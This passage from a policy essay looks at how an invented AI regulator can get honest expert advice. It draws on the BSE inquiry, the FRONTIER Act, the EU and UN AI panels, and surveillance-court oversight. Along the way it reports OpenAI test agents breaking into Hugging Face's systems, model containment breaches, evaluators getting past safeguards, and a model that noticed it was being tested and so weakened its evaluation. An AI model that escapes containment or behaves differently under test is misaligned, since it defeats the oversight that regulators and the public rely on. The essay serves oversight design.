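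The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered an earlier version of this argument in 1956. On his view, scientists should report the 4 percent and let someone else decide what to do about it. This is good advice for the commissioner's panel, which never needs to use the word "unsafe" in its findings. But it doesn't fully answer Douglas, because the 4 percent depends on many borderline calls. The testers had to decide how to score half-correct answers, how long to keep attacking the safeguards, and whether a volunteer with a biology degree counts as a novice.

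No adviser could list every such judgment, but she can list the few that matter most and show how the result would change if they were made differently. For example, she might write that volunteers with the model completed 12 percent more of the laboratory steps than those without it, or 31 percent more if half-finished steps count. The commissioner can then see that the result depends on a scoring choice and ask why it was made. Douglas still wanted to limit the influence of values. An adviser worried about a pandemic may demand stronger evidence that safeguards work, but she must never treat her wish to see the model refused as evidence that they don't. Disclosing the main judgments in this way keeps most of what is useful in the 1983 division, because the authority can find and overrule the important value judgments that remain in the advisers' estimates.

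### The BSE inquiry

Britain's experience with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") shows what can happen when advisers leave such judgments unstated. Government vets identified the disease in cattle in 1986. Two years later, ministers asked a working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood whether it threatened people. In February 1989 the working party described the risk to humans as remote, but said the consequences would be extremely serious if that assessment was wrong. It advised against putting cattle brain and similar tissues in baby food, but not against using them in food for everyone else.

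*BSE: Risk, Science and Governance* (2005), by Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, describes how policy had influenced this advice. Southwood later said that the working party had considered a wider ban but thought the agriculture ministry, which was responsible for both food safety and farmers' prosperity, would never accept it. The working party's guess about what officials would tolerate had therefore helped shape its recommendations, and readers could not tell because the report looked like a scientific assessment.

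Ministers and officials kept citing the report for years. The BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Nicholas Phillips, found in October 2000 that they had treated it as proof that the risk was remote, when it was a provisional opinion based on little evidence. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, publicly offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger to show that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The human disease has since killed nearly 180 people in the United Kingdom.

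The inquiry judged the government's campaign of reassurance a mistake, but did not find that the government had lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent a panic. The campaign also weakened the government's precautions. In 1989 ministers had gone further than Southwood and banned the most dangerous tissues from all human food. But nobody had properly explained the possible danger to the people who had to enforce the ban, so some slaughterhouses applied it carelessly.

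If the working party had set out the wider ban as an option, with the evidence for and against it, ministers would have had to accept or reject it openly from the start. The commissioner's advisers could make the same mistake by playing down a danger because they expect her to approve the model. She should tell them to leave guesses about her decision out of their findings. They can still advise on whether a condition would work in practice, but they should do so separately, where she can see it.

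### How the FRONTIER Act defines acceptable mitigation

Southwood's group made a value judgment that nobody had clearly asked it to make. A US bill would require outside assessors to make one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The largest AI developers would have to hire an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a licensed private assessor, to judge whether their safeguards and procedures were adequate for achieving "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this definition the benchmark for the IVO's assessment.

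Suppose an IVO and its critics agree on all the facts. A model will bring benefits worth $5 billion a year, and it carries a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, which averages 50 deaths a year. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, a little less than US agencies typically do, the expected loss is $500 million a year and the model passes easily. A critic might hold that no product should carry more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing that many people, whatever its benefits. By that standard the risk is 50 times too high. More testing would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what risks a society should take, and the bill leaves that decision to the assessor.

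The definition also lets riskier models pass if they are more useful, so a model with twice the anticipated benefits could carry twice the risk. Some people would defend this, since societies accept more danger from cars than from toys. But the developer knows most about the benefits and profits from a high estimate of them, and the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify.

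IVOs would not be chosen for their ability to make such judgments. To get a license, an applicant would have to describe its benchmarks, its methods and its staff's technical qualifications. An IVO could also lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to meet the definition. But the official in charge of licenses could judge that a model failed because new facts had emerged, or only because the official weighed benefits against deaths differently than the IVO had. The bill also provides for expert panels, but they would advise that official on granting and revoking licenses, not inform an authority about the risks of a particular model before its release.

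That release decision would mostly stay with the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems would be doing the cost-benefit analysis themselves. The commerce secretary could step in, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, praises it for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard while letting verifiers compete to improve their methods. A single standard helps, but two verifiers could apply this one to the same model, find the same facts and reach opposite conclusions.

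Other parts of the bill make value judgments in the text itself, which is a better place for them. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also excludes information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model, the general-purpose kind behind chatbots. So a developer could not excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same information. Anthropic used this kind of comparison to defend Fable 5. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if every developer measures its model only against the others, the total risk can keep rising while each new model seems to add almost nothing.

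Congress could deal with the main definition in the same way, by either setting a risk limit itself or telling a named official to set one in public. The IVO would then only estimate whether a model stays below that limit. The estimates would still be rough, but an assessor's error would be a factual one that other experts could correct. Trahan had put forward a revised bill by December 2026, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) noted that it still contained no binding federal safety standards. The paper contrasts the bill with a rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, which would require models to meet standards set by the government.

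### Who can start the advice

An adviser who may only answer questions depends on the authority to ask the right ones. US drug advisory committees, for example, vote on questions that the Food and Drug Administration has written. This keeps experts to their task, but a non-expert authority may not know enough to ask about a new danger, or may prefer not to ask. A right to speak first would have let the Commerce Department's testers put their view of Fable 5 on record whether or not Lutnick asked for it.

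The European Union has given its AI advisers that right. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission selects. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a *qualified alert* when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the law's "systemic risk" class, which carries extra duties. The alert must give reasons. The Commission then decides whether to demand documents, test the model, require changes or do nothing.

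The Commission's 2024 draft rules called for a qualified majority of the panel, meaning more than half of the members by some margin, to send an alert. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued for a simple majority because an alert does not automatically lead to any measure against a model, while a missed alert could leave a serious danger unexamined. This applies Douglas's argument to a voting rule, since it holds that less agreement should be enough to raise an alarm when a false one would do little harm.

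False alarms take staff time to investigate, though. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Weekly alerts from a panel could overwhelm a unit of that size, and officials might stop taking them seriously.

The institute also wanted at least one panel member from every country in the EU and the European Free Trade Association, and no more than three from any one country. That would make the panel more representative, but it would fill about half the seats partly by nationality, even though the institute noted that advanced expertise in the field is scarce.

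The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, in their personal capacity. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. After a special meeting in October, the panel contributed questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies had lost control of their models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the questions as covering every case in which a model had breached its containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Contributing these questions gave the panel some influence over the evidence, which may matter as much as the right to send an alert.

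The Commission's account of the panel's work up to late November mentions no qualified alert. This is weak evidence that the panel had not sent one, since an alert might stay confidential. The Future of Life Institute had asked for alerts to be published without details that identify the model or company, along with a summary of the AI Office's response. Outsiders could then tell whether the panel had found nothing to report or the Commission had ignored its alerts.

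Other bodies can also advise unasked. Britain's Technology Advisory Panel may volunteer advice to the commissioner who oversees surveillance. The European Group on Ethics, part of the EU's Ethics Advice Mechanism, advises both on request and on its own initiative, and published advice on AI in November 2026. Ethicists can help an authority see whose interests she has overlooked, but they have no more mandate to decide for the public than virologists do.

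The right to give advice unasked gives advisers some political power, because a public warning can make it hard for an authority to approve a model. To limit this power, the commissioner could let her panel report a danger at any time but require it to state the evidence and recommend no decision. She could then promise to answer each report in writing within a fixed period.

### Advice that recommends no policy

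The *International AI Safety Report* separates advice from decisions more fully than the EU panel does. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contribute, and a panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international organizations reviews the drafts. The report summarizes the evidence on what AI can do, what the risks are and how well safeguards work, but it endorses no policy, so governments that disagree about regulation can all use it. Because it covers AI in general, though, the commissioner could learn from it how often safeguards fail but not how well the safeguards on this model work.

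The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, and Bengio is one of its two chairs. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 to produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. In September 2026 the panel also published a brief about a breach that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains that the panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen later. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable, a point British ministers failed to make about BSE.

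The same press release shows how hard it is to avoid policy altogether. It describes the traditional approach to safeguards as "unravelling" and quotes one panel member calling for new safeguards. Most readers would take this as support for stricter rules, even though the panel endorsed no particular rule.

Governments may also want influence over what such a panel writes. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a council of 40 member states that could change the wording of the yearly report by a two-thirds vote and add footnotes where states disagreed. They hoped this would make governments more willing to support the report. The footnotes would do little harm, because readers could see both the experts' finding and who objected to it. Letting states rewrite the report would be more dangerous, because readers might not be able to tell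 which sentences came from the experts. The commissioner should be free to reject her advisers' findings but should never edit them.

### Dividing the questions in the invented case

The commissioner can now replace "Is the model safe?" with narrower questions. Writing them down shows her that all five of her advisers study dangers and none can estimate how many patients the model would help. She needs a sixth adviser, perhaps a health economist. She should also answer the questions about acceptable risk before she sees the test results, or she may be tempted to adjust her limit to fit them.

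| Question | Who answers | How they answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often do people with basic laboratory training complete the difficult steps with the model than without it? | Advisers | They run or check an experiment, and report how they scored unclear results. |
| How likely is an attack that kills more than 1,000 people in the next year, with and without the release? | Advisers | They give a range for each case and the assumptions behind it. |
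| How many patients would the model help, and how much would a six-month delay cost them? | Advisers | The sixth adviser estimates this without relying only on the developer's figures. |
| How large a chance of a mass killing is acceptable in return for those benefits? | Authority | She sets a limit in advance and explains it publicly. |
| Should the competitor's coming release affect the decision or its timing? | Authority | She decides whether commercial pressure is a legitimate reason under her statute. |
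| Should the model's risk be compared with a world without AI, or with the models already on sale? | Both | Advisers estimate the difference for each comparison, and she chooses which one counts. |
| How strong must the evidence of a danger be before it counts against the application? | Both | Advisers explain how often each standard would lead to false alarms and missed dangers, and she chooses the standard. |
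| Would it be enough to limit the biology features to verified researchers? | Both | Advisers estimate how far this would lower the risk and how easily people could cheat, and she decides whether the remaining risk is within her limit. |

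## Getting evidence from the applicant: lessons from surveillance warrants

The commissioner's advisers cannot answer their questions yet, because the developer still holds the model and the test records. Nobody else who appears before the commissioner knows enough to dispute the results in the developer's application. In practice she is deciding a *one-sided application* (lawyers call it *ex parte*), a request that an authority rules on after hearing only the applicant.

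Judges who approve secret surveillance routinely hear from only one side. When an intelligence agency asks to intercept someone's calls or hack a computer, the judge can't invite the target to object without revealing the operation, and often knows little about the technology. Because no opponent will point out weaknesses in the request, the applicant owes the judge a *duty of candor*, which requires it to disclose the facts that count against its request as well as those that support it.

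The comparison with AI isn't exact, because an intelligence agency makes no profit from a warrant and most warrants affect far fewer people than a public AI model would. But the judge and the commissioner both depend on the applicant's own account of a technical matter, and surveillance courts have existed long enough for some of their mistakes to become known.

### Britain's double approval

The most intrusive surveillance in Britain usually needs two approvals. A minister first decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, meaning that the intrusion is not excessive for its purpose. A *judicial commissioner*, a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews the minister's decision. Except in emergencies, the agency has to wait for both approvals. The judges belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects the agencies afterward. Brian Leveson,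 a retired appeal judge, became its head in October 2019.

The judges can get advice from a Technology Advisory Panel, which the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the head of IPCO to maintain. The panel advises on how changing technology affects surveillance and how agencies could use their powers with less intrusion on privacy. It must advise when the head of IPCO tells it to. Its members have the same legal power as the judges to demand documents and information, though they must not endanger an operation or unduly hold up an agency's work. IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* states that the panel's advice "cannot constrain any decision" of the judges.

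These are strong powers for a very small group. According to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, the panel had six members in 2025, each contracted for 20 days a year, for a total of 120 days, or roughly half of one full-time job. The members divided their time about equally between advising the judges, joining inspections and following new technology, so the judges got perhaps 40 days of advice a year on more than 7,000 applications. The panel's chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, told the magazine that she works more than her allotted days. By November 2026, IPCO's website listed five members. The panel had never used its power to demand information.

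A judge may consult the panel but doesn't have to. In January 2025 the home secretary reportedly served Apple with a *technical capability notice*, an order to maintain the ability to give the authorities access to data. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption, which even Apple cannot unlock, from British users. Computer Weekly understood that Leveson had approved the notice without consulting the panel. IPCO would neither confirm nor deny that a notice existed, and Calder could not discuss the case.

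If the report is right, Leveson passed up advice on a question that his panel was well placed to answer. The question is whether a company can open encrypted data to one government without making it easier for criminals to get in. This is largely a technical matter, and many cryptographers think it can't be done. The act also provides for a separate Technical Advisory Board, whose members represent the companies that receive such notices and the agencies that want them. But that board examines a notice only if the company asks for a review after receiving it.

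Calder defended the arrangement in general terms. She said that the judges consult the panel appropriately and take its answers "very seriously", and that nobody had ignored its advice in her time. She also said that the panel would rarely get involved in the details of a case. She thought that more formal procedures would make the work bureaucratic and formulaic, and that the panel does well because the agencies trust it.

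Some evidence supports her view. In 2019 a panel member advised a judge who was about to approve two notices requiring telecommunications companies to keep records of the internet services their customers used. The law treats a web address differently from the content of a page, and the panel could explain why the line between them is not always clear. During inspections, panel members help IPCO's inspectors phrase technical questions and understand the answers. They also helped when inspectors spent 48 days in 2019 at MI5, the domestic security agency, which had mishandled data for years.

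Outsiders can check very little of this. IPCO describes much of the panel's advice as too sensitive to publish, and the head of IPCO decides what to release. Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, suggested to Computer Weekly that panel members appear before Parliament's intelligence committee, in private where necessary. That could let someone outside IPCO find out how often the judges ask for advice and what they do with it.

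### The US surveillance court

The United States has provided its surveillance judges with lawyers more often than with engineers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of 11 federal judges who meet in secret and hear only the government. Congress created it in 1978 to approve the surveillance of individual spies and terrorists. After the September 2001 attacks, it also began approving rules for programs that collect the communications of very large numbers of people.

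In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the court had secretly allowed the agency to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Congress responded in 2015 by requiring the court to appoint an *amicus* (short for amicus curiae, "friend of the court") if an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless the court finds this "not appropriate". An amicus is an outsider who gives the court legal or technical argument. The court may also appoint one in any other case, including for technical expertise.

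Patel and Koreh studied the first five years of this rule in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*. The court and the panel that hears its appeals made 17 appointments in 13 cases, compared with two in the 35 years before Snowden. The judges mostly rejected the amici's arguments and agreed with the government. The judges forced changes only where there was overwhelming evidence that an agency had broken existing rules, and most of the changes were modest. Patel and Koreh call the record "mixed at best". They measured success partly by how often the court sided against the government. This is a hard test, since the government may sometimes have had the better argument. They also credit the amici with making judges respond to privacy objections in opinions that the public could later read.

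The words "not appropriate" made it easy for judges to avoid appointing an amicus. In the first case under the new law, in June 2015, the government wanted to keep collecting phone records even though its legal authority had briefly lapsed. Although Judge Dennis Saylor accepted that such a question would normally call for an amicus, he did not appoint one because he thought the answer was obvious. But a judge who has heard only one side is badly placed to know that the other side has no good argument. John Cline, a defense lawyer on the court's list of amici, resigned after more than two years without a case.

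The law allows technical experts on that list, but Patel and Koreh found the list weighted toward lawyers who had held senior posts in national security or prosecution. An amicus with that background can tell a judge that the government has misread a statute, but is less likely to notice that it has misdescribed how its software selects messages.

Congress changed the rules again in April 2024. When the court reviews the yearly plans for collecting foreigners' communications, it must now appoint an amicus with experience of both privacy and intelligence work, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. When an application targets an American, a lawyer designated by the court must give the judge a written analysis of the application's weaknesses. But a judge most needs an amicus to raise problems that the judge has missed, and the new law prevents this by confining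 her to the issues that the court has identified.

### The Dutch review board

In the Netherlands, a technical expert helps make the decision. Since May 2018, a three-member board known by its Dutch initials, TIB, has reviewed requests by the two intelligence services to use their most intrusive powers. The minister approves a request first, and the service may not begin until the board has found the approval lawful. At least two members must be experienced judges. The third seat has gone to a technologist, first Ronald Prins, who co-founded a computer security company, and then Bert Hubert, who had written software that runs part of the internet's address system.

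This avoids the problem in the Apple case, because nobody has to remember to consult the expert. Hubert read the requests himself and could tell two judges that a planned hack might damage computers belonging to people not under suspicion. But the expert also votes on whether an intrusion is proportionate, a value judgment that his technical training doesn't help him make. A single expert can't cover every field either. An AI board with one expert seat would have to choose between someone who knows pathogens and someone who knows how to break safeguards.

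The Dutch later dismantled part of this design. The services complained that approval in advance was too slow for pursuing foreign hackers, who move quickly from one server to another. Hubert resigned in 2022 over a bill that would move much of the technical review to a later stage. A temporary version of the law took effect in July 2024 for investigations of countries that run hacking campaigns against the Netherlands. In these investigations, a second body checks some of the technical risks during an operation and can order the service to stop. Ministers can now also appeal the board's rulings to the country's highest administrative court.

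Review during an operation makes sense when the operation can be stopped before it does much damage. It would suit an AI model that runs on the developer's own computers, since the developer can withdraw it, but not a model whose files anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

The commissioner can get most of the Dutch board's advantage without giving an engineer a vote. Her statute could make an approval invalid unless her advisers have first reported to her in writing. She could reject their advice, but she could not skip this step, as Leveson reportedly did, or decide in advance that the answer was obvious, as Saylor did.

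### When the applicant is not candid

These designs do little good if the applicant's account of the facts is false. In October 2016 the FBI asked the US surveillance court for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, as a suspected Russian agent. It renewed the request three times, and a different judge approved each of the four applications.

The Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported in December 2019 that the applications contained at least 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that another US agency had approved Page as a contact for several years, which changed the significance of some of Page's dealings with Russians. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for that agency, and later pleaded guilty to making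 a false statement. The inspector general found no evidence that the agents in charge had intended to mislead the court, but received no satisfactory explanation for so many mistakes.

An amicus who saw only the applications would probably have missed these errors, because the missing facts were in the FBI's files. The inspector general's staff found them by reading more than a million documents and interviewing more than 100 people. The court later appointed an amicus, former Justice Department official David Kris, to review the FBI's plans for preventing such errors. Patel and Koreh point out that no published decision up to then showed an amicus helping with an application to monitor a particular person.

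In Britain, MI5 misled the overseers even though they saw the files. The case concerned a neo-Nazi known as Agent X, who informed on extremists for MI5 and abused his girlfriend. In June 2020 an MI5 officer told a BBC reporter, Daniel De Simone, that X was an agent, hoping to stop a story about X. That broke MI5's policy of neither confirming nor denying whether someone is an agent. When the government went to court in January 2022 to stop the BBC from naming X, a senior MI5 officer signed a statement that the agency had kept to the policy.

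IPCO began looking into X's case that year and later published its own account (IPCO, 2025). Its inspectors read MI5's records and correctly concluded that MI5 had told the BBC about X. In February 2023 they sent MI5 a draft of their report to check the facts, and MI5 denied this finding. In April they asked for records from the time that would support the denial, and Leveson asked again in writing in December. MI5 had none to offer. It instead gave firm assurances and copies of evidence it had prepared for the High Court, and IPCO removed the correct finding from its report.

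The court evidence repeated the false account in MI5's assurances, so it was not the second source it appeared to be. By then IPCO had MI5's records and an unsupported denial that contradicted them, and it accepted the denial. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* reports that one of the records authorized the disclosure. The final report also wrongly claimed that De Simone's witness statement confirmed MI5's version. IPCO told the BBC that this was its own reading of the statement.

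IPCO has a partial defense. It maintains that the disclosure mattered less to its inspection than the lack of a proper record of it, and it strengthened its criticism of MI5's record-keeping in the final version. That criticism was fair, but the missing records should also have made IPCO more skeptical of the denial.

The truth came out because De Simone had kept notes and recordings of the calls. In July 2025 three senior judges found in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) that MI5 had misled two courts, as well as IPCO and the *special advocates*, who are security-cleared lawyers representing a party that may not see secret evidence. The judges also rejected MI5's internal inquiries as seriously deficient. They advised that in future cases evidence should come from the person with the most direct knowledge of the matter. If an official speaks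 for the whole organization, the official should name the people who supplied the information and explain how far it has been independently checked.

A fuller investigation, by IPCO's deputy head John Goldring, shows why that advice was needed. IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2025) mentions "a great many documents" beyond those MI5 had given the courts. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the officer who spoke to De Simone knew all along what he had done and failed to report it, and others at MI5 knew too. MI5's lawyers had not explained the duty of candor to the people whose information went into the official statements, because they assumed everyone already understood it. *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (Lawless, 2026) reported that the home secretary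 promised urgent action to strengthen oversight of MI5.

Something similar could happen at an AI company without anybody planning it. An engineer gets a worrying test result and mentions it to a manager, who thinks the test was badly designed. The employee who writes the application never hears about it and states in good faith that no test gave a worrying result.

### What approval rates can show

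Critics of surveillance courts often point out that the courts rarely refuse applications. From 1979 to 2012, the US court approved nearly 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 13 refusals out of about 7,200 applications that the judges had the power to refuse, or about 0.2 percent.

These figures don't prove that the judges are rubber stamps. An agency that expects a strict judge will drop its weakest requests and prepare the rest carefully, which may leave the judge little to refuse. Judges can also get an application changed without refusing it. In 2013 the US court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that over three months about 24 percent of applications had changed substantially after the court raised questions. In Britain in 2024, the judges asked the applicant for clarification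 in 93 cases, about seven times as many as they refused. Most of those applicants then supplied enough information or revised the request.

British requests for *communications data* (records of who contacted whom and when, but not what they said) are a clearer example. IPCO's own staff decide most of these requests.

| Communications data requests, 2024 | Number | Share of decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
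| Authorized | 291,345 | 90.9% |
| Returned to the applicant for more work | 29,129 | 9.1% |
| Rejected | 65 | 0.02% |

IPCO rejected one request in 5,000 but sent back one in eleven, so counting only rejections would understate how often it objects. Some of the requests it sent back may have needed only a correction to the paperwork.

Low refusal rates don't show that the judges are careful, either. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* treats the small number of refusals as a sign of careful preparation by the agencies and rigor by the judges. But judges who signed everything would also have a low refusal rate. Judges approved all four Carter Page applications, and a careful judge might have done so as readily as a careless one, because the errors were not visible in the documents.

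Approval rates cannot show how common or how serious the errors in applications are. A better test is to compare a sample of approved applications with the applicant's files. The inspector general did this in 2020 with 29 other FBI surveillance applications. For four of them, the FBI could not find the file meant to support the facts. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. The Justice Department later reviewed the 29 applications and reported that only two of the errors were material, and that neither made the surveillance invalid. So sloppiness was common, but applications as bad as those against Page may have been rare.

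The commissioner will probably approve most of the models that reach her, since developers won't want to spend months on an application they expect to lose. She could publish how many applications developers withdrew or changed after questions from her advisers. She could also have someone check a few approved applications each year against the developers' records.

### What AI advisers need to see

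The same two cases suggest that the commissioner's advisers should ask for records that employees made at the time for their own use. Those records are much less likely to contain errors that favor the company. A summary written for the application is the weakest evidence, because its author may not know what has been left out.

| Evidence | What advisers could learn from it | How it could still mislead them |
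|---|---|---|
| Access to the model, both as the public would get it and with its safeguards switched off | Whether they get the same results as the developer, and what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | The developer may change the model after the tests, or the model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. |
| Raw results of every evaluation, including abandoned ones, with transcripts and scoring rules | Whether the application describes the results fairly, and how the developer scored half-correct answers | Employees may have run informal tests without keeping records. |
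| Incident logs from training, internal use and earlier releases | Whether the model has got around restrictions or helped someone do harm outside a test | Employees may not have noticed an incident, or may have logged it as an ordinary fault. |
| Interviews with the employees who ran the tests, without their managers | What worried them, who disagreed, and why a record is missing | Employees may fear for their jobs, or honestly misremember. |

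In 2025 outside evaluators got some of this, by agreement with the companies. Anthropic gave the US and British government testing centers early versions of its safeguards, versions of its models with different levels of protection, and internal documents. The testers found ways around the safeguards, including one serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of patching it. OpenAI gave the British testers models trained not to refuse requests, and let them see the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The US testers found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that would have let an attacker take over the computer it was using under some conditions. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

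Both companies wrote their own accounts of these exercises and had an interest in reporting that the arrangement works. Still, testers with only the public version would have had much more trouble finding the same weaknesses. When a safeguard blocks an attack, someone outside the company usually can't tell whether the attack nearly succeeded. Anthropic's testers could see the safeguard's scores as they worked, so they knew when they were close to getting past it.

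METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It could read the model's full written reasoning, and OpenAI answered specific questions about how it had trained the model. Written answers to precise questions are better than a general assurance because they are less likely to mislead by accident. But METR had to take the answers on trust, much as IPCO did with MI5. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to review and approve its report, and an adviser who works under that condition cannot assure the authority that nothing has been left out.

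Evaluators often had little time. METR had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model in spring 2025, and warned that a longer evaluation would probably reveal more. Early in 2026 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before release. Apollo saw no extreme misbehavior in its first tests, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results showed little about how the model would behave elsewhere. Apollo would have needed substantial further experiments to learn more. The 30 days in the US government's voluntary framework are longer than evaluators have often had, but may still be too short for experiments with human volunteers.

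These evaluators mostly studied the model. They seldom got to search a company's incident logs or interview its staff freely, which is how someone would look for a result the company had left out. The EU's scientific panel came closer in October 2026, when it contributed questions about containment breaches, but the companies would still be answering from logs they had searched themselves.

The commissioner therefore needs a legal right to all four kinds of evidence, and her advisers should use it in every case. Calder's panel never used its power to demand information, partly because it valued the agencies' trust. Advisers who send a formal demand only when they are suspicious are accusing the applicant, so they will put off sending one. They can avoid this problem by sending every applicant the same demand on the first day.

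Even a legal right to evidence may not be enough when the applicant is powerful. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give Leveson certain documents, the first time a public body had done so. Leveson challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024. The commissioner has a simpler remedy that Leveson lacked, because she can decline to start the review period for an application until the evidence is complete. The developer wants a quick decision, so delay would hurt it more than her.

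Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material confidential. Test transcripts may contain instructions for growing a pathogen, and a rival could use details of the training. The advisers can read sensitive material in a secure room and leave it out of any public report. But the developer shouldn't be able to choose which advisers see it. IPCO once tried to hire a privacy expert, Eric Kind, as its head of investigations, and gave up after MI5 objected to Kind's work with campaign groups. According to Computer Weekly, a court found that the government had unfairly refused Kind security clearance.

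The commissioner also needs a rule for missing records. Suppose her microbiologist reads the raw results and finds a test with 20 volunteers that the developer stopped halfway and didn't mention in the application. The volunteers who had the model were doing far better than those without it. The developer says that the laboratory instructions were faulty and the results meaningless.

The developer's explanation may be true, since a faulty test proves nothing and a careful company would stop one. So the microbiologist asks for the message or meeting note that first reported the fault, and asks to speak to the person who wrote it. If the note predates the worrying results, the explanation is believable. If the developer can produce only a statement written for the application, the finding should stay in the advisers' report, with the developer's explanation beside it. This rule will sometimes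 be unfair to an honest company that keeps poor records, but the company can keep better ones, and the commissioner has no other way to find out what happened.

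## Opposing experts, neutral experts and joint sessions

The commissioner's advisers now have the developer's records but disagree with the developer about what they mean. Her microbiologist thinks the abandoned test with 20 volunteers points to a real danger. The developer's biologist blames the faulty laboratory instructions. The commissioner can't redo the analysis, so she has to learn what she can from hearing the two argue.

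Judges also have to decide questions outside their expertise, and they have tried several ways of hearing experts. Usually each side brings its own experts, and the other side's lawyer questions them. A judge can instead appoint a neutral expert. In a *joint expert session*, opposing experts first meet to list what they agree and disagree on, then give evidence together and question each other.

### Experts chosen by each side

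Supporters of cross-examination argue that a lawyer who wants to find a flaw in an expert's evidence will look harder than a judge would. Critics object that the experts work for whoever hired them. An English judge called them "paid agents" in 1873, and Lord Woolf called them "hired guns" in 1995 when he was reviewing the English civil courts.

Garry Downes, an Australian judge, thinks this complaint is exaggerated. He spent 32 years as a barrister before becoming president of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. In *The Use of Expert Witnesses in Court and International Arbitration Processes* (Downes, 2006), he says very few of the experts he questioned or heard deliberately shaped their evidence to suit a client. He sees nothing wrong with an expert making the best case for one side, as long as she is open about its weaknesses.

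Even if Downes is right about honesty, the side that hires an expert still chooses which one. Edmond (2009) points out in *Merton and the Hot Tub* that lawyers often pick experts because the experts already hold a useful view. Suppose the developer asked 20 biologists about the abandoned test and hired the one who was least worried. She could be sincere and still give the commissioner a misleading idea of what biologists think. The commissioner should ask how many experts the developer consulted and what the others said.

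Cross-examination may not expose the problem. In the experiment with mock jurors described earlier, a lawyer's questions about a flawed psychological test did not help the jurors judge its quality. Cross-examination also requires an opponent, and the developer's application has none unless the commissioner arranges one.

Lawsuits about AI have so far provided little evidence of how well courts can judge the danger of a model. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund, which a court could decide without finding out how dangerous any model was. One of the most widely reported expert opinions in the case came from Musk's financial expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who calculated that OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongfully gained between $79 billion and $134 billion.

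California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, is closer to the commissioner's question. It concerns the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the court may need experts to explain what a careful developer would have foreseen. The case is weeks old, so no trial has tested the experts' evidence. A party to a lawsuit can usually make the other side hand over relevant records, which gives California an advantage over most outside critics of AI companies.

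### What economists say about interested advisers

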